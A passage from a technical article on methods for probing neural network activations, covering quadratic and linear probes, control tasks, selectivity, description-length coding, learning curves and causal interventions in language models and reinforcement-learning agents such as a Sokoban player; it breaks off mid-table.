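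Some representations seem to be nonlinear under any natural description. In examples from the survey by Lee and colleagues, two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, others arrange numbers along a spiral, and one older type of network encodes a word's position in a set of concentric shells. A linear probe fails on these representations only for some labels. For example, a straight cut through the circle can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

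### Why polynomials are a natural next step

A quadratic probe is an alternative to both linear and network probes. It takes a weighted sum of the units, their squares and the products of pairs of units. It handles both of the nonlinear cases above, since −(u − 0.5)² is highest in the middle of the range and the product ab is +1 when the two features match and −1 when they don't.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for preferring such probes. The argument starts from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose two language models give identical scores to every possible next word, their final activations vary in every direction, and the weights that turn activations into scores don't ignore any direction. Then an invertible linear map must turn one model's activations into the other's, with a constant shift added if the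 scores include constants. A type of probe meant to detect what the models represent should therefore work equally well in both sets of coordinates.

Lee and Kondor turn this into two requirements for a family of probes, the set of all scoring functions that one type of probe can produce. The first is stability, which means that any scoring function in the family must remain in it after any invertible linear change of coordinates combined with any shift. Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of the old coordinates is also a weighted sum of the new ones, up to a constant. Single-unit readouts fail because a rotation can turn one unit into a mixture of several.

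The family must also be simple, meaning that it consists of all the weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions and nothing else. For linear probes on 256 units, the list has 257 entries, one for each unit and one for the constant.

They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero. Degree one gives linear probes and degree two gives quadratic probes.

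The case of a single unit x shows how the proof might go. If the list of building blocks contains x², it must also contain x and the constant, because shifting x² gives (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. Further shifts and rescalings produce only weighted sums of these three, so the list is complete. For the exponential function eˣ, rescaling x gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the list never ends. The list for ReLU never ends either, because ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2), ReLU(x − 3) and so on each bend at a different point and need their own entries. With two units x and y, a change of coordinates can turn x² into (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², so a stable family that contains squares must also contain products.

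A network probe with 16 hidden nodes can adapt to any linear change of coordinates by adjusting its first layer of weights, so the set of such probes stays the same. The theorem excludes this set because it fails the simplicity requirement, since the sum of two of these probes may need 32 nodes. Someone who defines a simple probe differently, such as by limiting the number of nodes, has no reason to rule out small networks.

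The argument also fits a DQN less well than a language model. The proof requires at least as many output scores as hidden units. A language model can meet this condition because it scores tens of thousands of possible next words, but Wichers's agent has only three Q-values. Two such agents could have identical Q-values and still have activations that no linear map relates, because the Q-values do not depend on most directions in the layer. Linear changes of coordinates are still possible in a DQN, so stability under them is still desirable, but other changes can also leave behaviour the same. For earlier layers, Lee and Kondor note that other symmetries may apply even in language models and might allow other kinds of probe.

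### Where degree two helped

Lee and Kondor first checked the theory on synthetic data. They encoded two features, each +1 or −1, in 64 coordinates and tested whether probes could detect when the features matched. Linear probes were 50.1% accurate and quadratic probes 100%. They then gave language models three statements, each true or false, and probed the activations for whether an odd number were true, which requires a cubic polynomial. Linear probes had AUCs of 0.42 to 0.48, quadratic probes at most 0.68, and cubic probes at least 0.999 in every layer tested.

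The main test on real language used subject–verb agreement. "The dogs run" is correct because the subject and the verb are both plural. Agreement depends on whether the two grammatical numbers match, which makes predicting it an exclusive-or problem. Thirty linear probes were trained to detect simple grammatical properties, such as whether a word is plural. Applying them to a subject and a verb gave 60 scores per pair, which a second probe used to predict whether the two words agreed.

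They compared three versions of this second probe: a linear one, a full quadratic one, and a restricted quadratic one that adds a linear part to a single product of two weighted sums. These are the AUCs for three sizes of the Pythia language model:

| Model size | Linear | Full quadratic | One product | Gain of one product over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
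| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe can represent everything the restricted one can, but it scored lower because it overfitted, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on the 4,000 training pairs. The linear probe scored well above 0.5, perhaps because the four combinations of singular and plural were not equally common, as in the example with 80% of humans wanting apples.

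These gains apply to probes trained on the 60 scores. When Lee and Kondor gave a probe the raw activations and their products, its AUC was only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 for a linear probe. A degree-two probe helped most when other probes, trained on their own labels, had already extracted the features it multiplied. Someone with only 50 satisfaction labels would not have those other probes unless the simpler features were easy to label.

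Another of their tests is closer to human preferences. A chatbot's reply is inappropriate if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so inappropriateness is again an exclusive-or, this time of risk and refusal. With one probe score for each feature, a linear combination reached an AUC of 0.906 and the one-product version 0.976.

A linear probe is enough for many features. On the smallest model's activations, a linear probe classified words as singular or plural with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for a full quadratic probe. The linear probe had 513 parameters and took 38 seconds to train, while the quadratic probe had 131,841 and took 44 minutes.

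Small network probes were less dependable in one comparison. Lee and Kondor retrained several types of probe after random changes of coordinates, using 29 inputs and labels that depended on interactions between features. The one-product probe averaged an AUC of 0.985 and hardly varied. A small network with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A linear probe averaged 0.969 on the same data, so the network's low average probably reflects failed training runs. A poor score from one network probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

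### Choosing a probe

These results suggest trying probes in order of complexity: a single unit, a linear probe, a quadratic probe and a small network. All four should use the same labels and test states, and should be tuned equally thoroughly. A more complex probe is worth keeping only if its advantage is larger than the variation in results between sets of labels.

| Step | What a higher score suggests | What to check next |
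|---|---|---|
| Unit to linear | Several units carry the signal, or the label compares quantities | Whether the units with the largest weights detect different causes of dissatisfaction |
| Linear to quadratic | The label depends on a middle range or on whether features match | Whether a linear probe works for a different definition of the label |
| Quadratic to small network | The label depends on three or more features together or on a more complicated curve, or the probe is solving the task itself | Whether a cubic probe on a few combined values does as well |

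With 50 labels, the researcher needs to limit the number of parameters in the quadratic step. A full quadratic probe on 256 units has 33,153 parameters, and even the one-product version has 772. Reducing the activations to ten values by principal component analysis cuts these counts to 66 and 34. But the reduction can discard a feature that varies little but matters to the label, so the researcher should test the linear probe on the same ten values as well as on all the units. Otherwise, a loss from the reduction could cancel a gain from the products.

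If a more complex probe does no better, 50 labels may be too few to train it. In a simulation, the researcher can repeat the comparison with 5,000 labels. If a network probe does better only with the larger set, it has found something that the simpler probes miss, but it offers no advantage to someone who can label only 50 states.

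## Checking that the probe reads the agent instead of solving the task itself

A neural network probe trained on thousands of labels could score well by learning to compute the human's satisfaction from whatever information about the scene the activations contain. The agent's training would then have contributed little to the score. To measure that contribution, a researcher has to compare the score with that of a probe trained on the same labels without using anything the agent learned.

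### The limit on what activations can contain

An agent without memory computes its activations from its current observation alone, so the activations can't contain more information about the human than the observation does. Wichers reports scores of 0.93 for the activations and 0.80 for the image, but an ideal predictor trained on the image would have scored at least 0.93.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state this limit in terms of mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the label, X the observation and A the activations, then

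I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The inequality holds whenever A is a function of X. The two sides are equal if no two observations produce the same activations. They may differ for a DQN, because it can give two states identical activations if every action has the same Q-value in both.

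A higher AUC from activations therefore means that a predictor can extract the label more easily from a few examples. Information can be present but hard to extract. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which contains a lot of information about the enemy's plan but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

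If an agent has memory, though, its activations depend on everything it has observed so far, so they can contain facts that the current observation lacks. Suppose the human's anger depends on apples that the agent took 20 steps ago and are no longer on the screen. A probe on the agent's memory could then beat even an ideal predictor trained on the current image. Pimentel and colleagues describe the same situation in language, where a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

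The limit still applies to an agent with memory, but to its whole history of observations. A fair baseline is therefore a predictor that also has memory and receives the same history. If the baseline receives only the current image, the comparison can't separate the agent's advantage in remembering the past from its advantage in representing it conveniently. The Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues had memory, so a baseline for them would need every observation since the start of the episode.

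### Comparisons and the explanations they test

Four comparisons test different explanations for a high score.

| Compare the probe with | Explanation it tests | In the 2020 gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| The same labels and the agent's observations | The label is just as easy to learn from the input | 0.80, against 0.93 for the probe |
| An untrained network of the same shape | The network's design makes the label easy, whatever its training | Not reported |
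| A trained agent with no reason to track the human | Any agent trained on such images would do | 0.79 |
| The same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe can learn almost any rule from these activations | Not reported |

The observation baseline is more informative when more effort goes into it, as the follow-up showed when its CNN reached 0.89. In the gridworld, the colours are random and irrelevant to the label, so a researcher could make many recoloured copies of each of the 50 labelled images and train the CNN on all of them with no extra human effort. The baseline should also have access to any unlabelled states that the probe's method uses.

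Without this baseline, a researcher can mistake a representation that makes information harder to extract for one that makes it easier. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and condenses each caption into one list of numbers. They trained a linear probe to identify the spatial relation in a caption, changed one relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and measured how often the probe named the new one. The probe on CLIP's list scored 0.070 above chance, a statistically clear result, but a probe on word counts scored 0.372 above chance. The relation was easy to extract from CLIP's activations at the changed word (0.930), so the model had the information but made it less accessible when it condensed the caption.

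An untrained network is worth testing because its random layers keep information from the input and mix it into many new combinations, some of which may happen to suit the label. For Othello-GPT, probes on random weights did much worse than network probes on trained weights, but for language models the difference is sometimes tiny. The researcher should test several random networks, giving the probe on each the same 50 labels and the same search for settings as the probe on the trained agent. If the probe does better on the trained agent, training mattered, though not necessarily because the agent learned to track the human. Comparison with the agent that has no reason to track the human addresses that doubt.

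### Control tasks and selectivity

If a researcher gives every state its own random label, as Zhang and colleagues did with photographs, no predictor can do better than guessing on new states, so the test score can't be used to evaluate the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) solved this by making the labels arbitrary but consistent.

They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence by a list of numbers that depends on the context. The real task was to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a tag at random, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it kept that tag everywhere it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could learn them only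 by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 nodes | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 nodes each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
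| One hidden layer, 10 nodes | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 nodes each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

(Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The larger network probes beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the arbitrary ones. Their small advantage on the real task could therefore come from their greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since it scored 71.2% on the arbitrary tags.

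A hidden layer of only 10 nodes raised the selectivity of the network probes with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped in this task, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary ones. Weight decay worked at the right strength. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, slightly reduced the selectivity of both network probes at a rate of 0.4, although it raised that of the linear probe to 29.8. Early stopping had little effect, so Wichers's use of it for every method is, on its own, only weak evidence that the probes were selective.

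In a harder task, the probe had to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as "dogs" depends on "run" in "dogs run". The control task randomly assigned each distinct word to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Weight decay raised its selectivity to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy to 90.5%. A probe that combined the two words' activations only through products was less accurate by default, at 89.0%, but had a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a more complex probe may sometimes be worthwhile, since simpler ones missed some information about sentence structure.

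Selectivity also showed a difference between networks that was barely visible in their accuracy. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a version with an untrained network above the word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained one, where the probe could more easily recognise individual words and memorise their tags. The probe on the trained layer reached about the same accuracy with less help from word identity, which suggests that training added more than the small gain in accuracy indicates.

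### A control task for the gridworld

In the gridworld, each combination of apple count and positions can stand in for a distinct word. The researcher lists the combinations, gives each one an arbitrary "yes" or "no", and labels every state by its combination. The probe then trains on 50 of these labels, with the same settings and split as for the real labels.

The number of combinations matters more here than it did in language. A probe that memorises perfectly is reliably right about a test state only if that state's combination appeared in training. Otherwise, it does no better than chance. With m equally common combinations and 50 training states, the expected share of test states whose combination appeared in training is 1 − (1 − 1/m)⁵⁰.

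| Combinations | Familiar test states | Accuracy of a perfect memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 70% |
| 200 | 22% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 52% |

Using exact counts and positions could easily produce thousands of combinations. Every probe would then score about 50% on the control and look perfectly selective. About 20 combinations would be better, for instance five ranges of apple count combined with four agent positions.

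With only 20 combinations, the arbitrary labels can resemble the real ones by chance. For example, a draw that gives "no" to most combinations with many apples would be close to the true rule about anger. The researcher should therefore give "yes" to exactly ten combinations, repeat the draw perhaps 20 times and average the results.

The control also needs to be run with a CNN on the images. The human is content when the apple count is below some threshold and angry above it. A CNN would probably learn that rule more easily than arbitrary labels, so it might be selective too. If the probe on the activations has a selectivity of 35 points and the CNN has 30, most of the 35 comes from the simplicity of the rule, and only the remaining 5 could come from the agent.

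Memorisation is probably a smaller danger here than it was for probes of ELMo. Even the smallest training set that Hewitt and Liang used, 400 sentences, contained about 9,500 words. A probe trained on fifty states has far fewer chances to learn an arbitrary rule that carries over to new states. The danger grows when a researcher increases the number of labels to 5,000 to train a complex probe adequately.

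### Plotting the score against the number of labels

The ranking of two predictors at 50 labels can change with more labels. Whitney and colleagues prove this with an example in which the label is "yes" if an odd number of certain hidden positions in a string of bits are 1. One representation gives the correct label, say, 90% of the time. The other gives the raw string, say 100 bits long.

A predictor that copies the noisy answer is 90% accurate no matter how many labels it has. A predictor trained on the raw string is no better than guessing after 50 labels. But each label gives an equation for which positions count, and after 120 random strings the equations almost certainly have only one solution, so accuracy rises to 100%. A researcher would therefore choose the noisy answer if they had 50 labels and the raw string if they had 200.

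Activations could act like the noisy answer. If the agent's last layer doesn't distinguish a frightened human from a contented one, the probe's curve will rise quickly and then level off, while the CNN's curve may rise slowly and eventually pass it. Wichers measured each curve only at 50 labels. A simulation can generate as many labels as needed, so a researcher could train both predictors on 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 5,000 labels and plot the curves.

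The curve also shows how many labels each representation needs to reach a given performance, which is more useful than knowing which predictor scores higher. Whitney and colleagues suggest first fixing the performance that counts as solving the task, then comparing the number of labels needed to reach it. If an AUC of 0.90 were good enough, and the probe needed 40 labels while the CNN needed 400, using the agent's activations would save 360 labels. If neither curve reached 0.90, the comparison would be premature.

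### Description-length probing

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) summarizes the whole curve in one number. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same set of states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a predictor, each yes-or-no label takes 1 bit. If both have the same probe and it gives probability p to the correct label, an efficient code takes only −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and the full bit when p is 0.5.

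Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so they build one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels at 1 bit each. Both then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random weights, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. This is the online code, and for yes-or-no labels its length is

L = t₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

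where t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum covers all later labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. The code is short if the probe learns quickly.

Here is an invented example with 400 labels:

| Labels already sent | Size of next block | Bits per label, activations | Bits per label, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
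| 50 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The totals are about 158 bits for the activations and 199 for the image. The two predictors are equally good after 200 labels, so the 41-bit difference comes entirely from the activation-based predictor learning faster.

The variational code measures the probe's complexity directly. Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. Training minimises the total number of bits, so it removes parts of the probe that don't save more bits on the labels than they take to send. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training.

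Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's real and arbitrary tags, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 nodes. The table gives accuracy and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, arbitrary | Code, real | Code, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
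| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. Each word has one fixed vector there, which is enough to look up an arbitrary tag but not to tell whether "love" is used as a noun. The code for the arbitrary tags was still much longer, because the probe needed many examples to learn them. Of ten probe designs at this layer, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real tags.

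Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another version of the tagging task, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate, and one on a network with random weights above the word vectors was 95.7% accurate. The code lengths were 192,000 bits for ELMo and 294,000 for the random network, about 50% more. The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

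Description length has weaknesses when labels are few. Whitney and colleagues point out that it varies with the order of the examples, so the researcher should average it over many random orders. It also depends on the number of labels, so it can favour the noisy answer in a small dataset and the raw string in a large one. Unlike AUC, it penalises overconfidence. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the code, and a few such mistakes can make the code longer than it would be without a probe. Weight decay helps keep the early probes from being overconfident.

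### Simple or complex probes

Researchers usually argue for simple probes because a complex one can solve the task itself. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Its success would then not show how the network organises the information. A linear probe can compute less, so its success is better evidence that the information is organised in a way that makes it easy to read.

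By contrast, Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the purpose of a probe is to estimate how much information a representation contains, researchers should use the best probe available, however complex. Any probe gives a lower bound on that information, equal to the label entropy H(Y) minus the probe's average loss in bits on new data, and a better probe raises the bound. For balanced binary labels, a loss of 0.4 bits means that the activations contain at least 0.6 bits of information about satisfaction. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

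Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. They argue that the ideal predictor for a control task's arbitrary tags is a lookup table, so choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that memorises badly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had found that their network probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. They suggested that the probe was combining features in ways the model did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network probe made fewer errors overall, so a simple probe would mislead more often.

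Their argument implies that a perfect probe would recover exactly as much information from BERT, a widely used language model, as from the original sentence. They accept the awkward consequence that such a probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract information, which had no good definition at the time. Description-length probing, published within weeks of their paper, provides one.

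"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" shows how much a probe's estimate of information depends on the data. It compared BERT's output, which depends on context, with fixed word vectors, using the best of 50 neural network probes for each. In theory, BERT's output contains at least as much information about a word's grammatical tag as the fixed vectors do. Yet the estimated gain from using BERT was negative in six of eleven languages, because limited data left the BERT probes further from the best possible predictions. With 50 labels, a large probe is likely to have the same problem, and a linear probe may give the higher estimate.

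The choice of method therefore depends on the purpose. Simple probes, control tasks and learning curves are better suited to saving labels, because they show how easily the information can be extracted. A flexible probe trained on thousands of labels is better for checking whether a layer has discarded information, such as the difference between a frightened human and a contented one. If that probe fails on the activations while a CNN succeeds on the images, the layer has probably lost the information.

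### Apparent successes that a control removed

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows both the value and the risk of a more flexible probe. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. He tested whether the correct answer could be read from an unsteered model's activations in 72 cases (12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on each of six models).

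The first method applied the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, without any training. In 61 cases, it ranked the correct answer among its top ten predictions often enough to count as a success. Rescaling each unit before applying the output layer succeeded in one more case. Only a network probe succeeded in another five, and no method succeeded in the last five.

Nadaf trained a second copy of each network probe on the same activations after shuffling which answer belonged to which input. A case counted as a success only if the real probe's top-ten accuracy exceeded the copy's by at least 0.05. This removed six apparent successes, one for each model, all on naming an object's colour. The real probes scored 0.82 to 0.88, but the copies scored 0.88 to 0.99. Most objects have one of a few colours, so a probe can list the ten most common and usually be right without using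 the activations.

This control serves a different purpose from the one for ELMo. Nadaf tested the probes on inputs that were absent from training, so the copies could not succeed by remembering individual inputs, only by using the frequencies of the answers. A satisfaction probe cannot raise its AUC by using those frequencies.

A failed control also doesn't mean that the information is missing. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the control showed that the network probe's score was uninformative, but the untrained method still found the colours.

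In the five cases where only the network probe decoded the information, Nadaf describes that information as nonlinearly encoded. The results don't establish this, because neither of the simpler methods was a trained linear probe, which could have found directions that the output layer ignores. One of the five cases was also marginal, with a top-ten accuracy of 0.118 against a threshold of 0.10. The strongest case was naming a word's first letter in one Gemma model, where accuracy rose from 0.081 with the output layer to 0.912 with the network probe, while the shuffled copy reached 0.346.

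### Flexible maps can fit a random network

Interventions test what the network does with its activations, but many of them still face the dispute over complexity. They rely on a learned map, and a sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

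In one task, a network receives four inputs and must decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?" An algorithm might work out the first answer, store it and then compare it with the second. To test whether the network does the same, the researcher trains a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and reserves some of these for the stored answer. The researcher then replaces the reserved coordinates with their values from a different set of four inputs, reverses the map and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

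The theorem says that, if the map can be any reversible function, one exists that passes this test perfectly for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces every possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
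- The network solves the task.

Two different algorithms for the same task would therefore both pass, so the test could not show which one the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but assumes that the network represents everything linearly.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem, since the maps also worked on networks that could not solve the task. On the equality task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with a small network with random weights. They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The maps were almost perfect for models of every size with random weights. For the largest model, the most flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout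 training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did, but sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

The maps failed, however, when the names in the test sentences were absent from training. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that someone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A gridworld experiment can use the same check by training the probe on some button arrangements and testing it on others. Any intervention that depends on a learned map should also be tried on an untrained agent. If it works equally well there, its success is not evidence about what the trained agent learned.

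## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the activations contain information about preference satisfaction. The agent may not use that information to choose its actions. This is probably true of Wichers's no-penalty agents, since a probe could predict satisfaction from their activations even though satisfaction didn't affect their reward.

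In the formula for Q-values, h affects a DQN's ranking of actions a and b only through (w_a − w_b) · h. With three actions, two such differences determine the full ranking. If the last hidden layer has 256 units, its activations can therefore change along 254 independent directions without affecting the agent's choice, and a probe can use information from any of them.

An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and letting the rest of the network run as normal. If it does, its behaviour should change in a predictable way. Examples include the Othello-GPT experiments that changed a disc's colour and experiments that zeroed value units in language models.

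### How to change the activations

When the probe reads a single unit, the researcher replaces that unit's value with its average in angry states and leaves the other units unchanged. The average is safer than an extreme value, which the later layers may never have received in training.

For a linear probe, the researcher adds a multiple of its weight vector, h' = h + αw. Since w points towards "satisfied", a negative α pushes towards "angry". Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, adjust the size of the push to each state:

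h' = h + w · max(0, t − w · h) / |w|²

This is the smallest change that raises the score w · h to at least t. If t = 13, w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score is 3, and adding 0.4w raises it to 13 and gives h' = (2.2, 1.6). A state that already scores above 13 stays as it is. To lower the satisfaction score, the researcher uses −w in place of w.

A network probe has no single weight vector, so the best direction differs from state to state. The researcher computes the loss L that the probe would have if the wanted label were correct, and moves the activations down its gradient:

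h' = h − α ∂L/∂h

The method changes the activations in small steps until the probe predicts the desired label with enough confidence. For a linear probe and the desired label "no", the gradient is p · w, where p is the predicted probability of satisfaction and w is the probe's weight vector. Each step therefore moves the activations along −w, and the steps shrink as p approaches 0.

Tucker and colleagues used the gradient method on trained agents that drove simulated cars through a junction. When they hid nearby cars from one of two agents, only 86% of trials ended without a collision. They then changed that agent's activations until a probe's output correctly indicated whether another car was near the junction, and the median collision-free rate rose above 99%. In another task, one agent had to communicate its location so that its partner could find it. The pair never succeeded when that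 agent received a false location as input, but correcting its activations raised their success rate to almost 80%. They did not compare these results with the effects of random changes to the activations, though a random change would be unlikely to supply the right location.

### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations of two B inputs, and the network then classified both as A. But for one of them, the whole effect came from a ReLU unit that is zero for every natural input of either class. When they moved the edited activations back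 among the natural A activations, the effect disappeared.

Even a small edit can give the later layers a combination of activations that no real state produces. For example, a researcher might set an "anger" unit in the gridworld agent to its average value in angry states while another unit still encodes only two apples.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless, since the next layer's weights may cancel it completely. They recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one may change behaviour in another. A researcher can also check whether the edit switches on later ReLU units that output zero in every recorded state.

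### Directions that only correlate with the one the agent uses

A probe's weight vector can point in a different direction from the average difference between satisfied and unsatisfied states. In an earlier example, one unit encoded satisfaction plus brightness and another only brightness, so the ideal linear probe had the weights (1, −1). Adding this vector to the activations raises the first unit and lowers the second. The changed activations represent a darker scene as well as a more satisfied human, although satisfied states are no darker than others. Subtracting the average activations of unsatisfied states from those of satisfied states gives a direction that changes only the first unit.

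*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses cosine similarity to measure this mismatch for 150 linear probes on two language models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between the probes' weight vectors and a direction that almost exactly matched the difference between the class averages was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), directions built from class averages classified statements about as accurately as ordinary linear probes and had more influence on the language model's output.

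A probe may put some of its weight on directions that have no effect on behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe weights it heavily but changes along it barely affect the network's output, and finds that probes trained without a penalty on their weights favour such directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. This made pushing activations along the probes' weights much more effective and reduced median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

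The agent may also store the same information twice. Tucker and colleagues estimated that each half of a 128-unit layer in one of their agents contained 0.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of information about nearby obstacles. The whole layer contained only 0.8, so most of the information was in both halves. If the probe relies on one copy and the agent on the other, pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the agent's behavior. Training the probe with dropout should counter this. It often made the interventions in this task more effective, but it made no significant difference at the junction.

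The test can also falsely succeed when the probe reads something that is only correlated with anger. Suppose the agent decides when to press the fence button by counting apples and has no separate representation of anger. A probe for anger will then rely on the apple count, and pushing the activations towards "angry" will make the agent press the button sooner.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues combined probes, observation baselines and interventions in one study. Their agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model for predicting the results of its moves. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

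The agent has three layers of memory, each with a cell state of 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Linear probes used these numbers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. A probe that takes the 32 numbers for one square has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, and one that takes a 3-by-3 block of squares has 1,440.

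The observation baselines received the raw input for the same squares and did far worse than the probes. In one comparison, the probes' F1 score for "up" was between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on the layer, while the baseline scored 0 because it almost always predicted "never". The larger block improved the baselines considerably but hardly helped the probes on the cell state. The agent therefore seems to store its predictions about each square at that square.

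When the decoded answers were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a short route would not work, the agent often replaced it with a longer one that would. The decoded paths became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

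To test whether these paths guided the agent, the researchers designed 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the cell state at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also intervened with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

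| Route changed | Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
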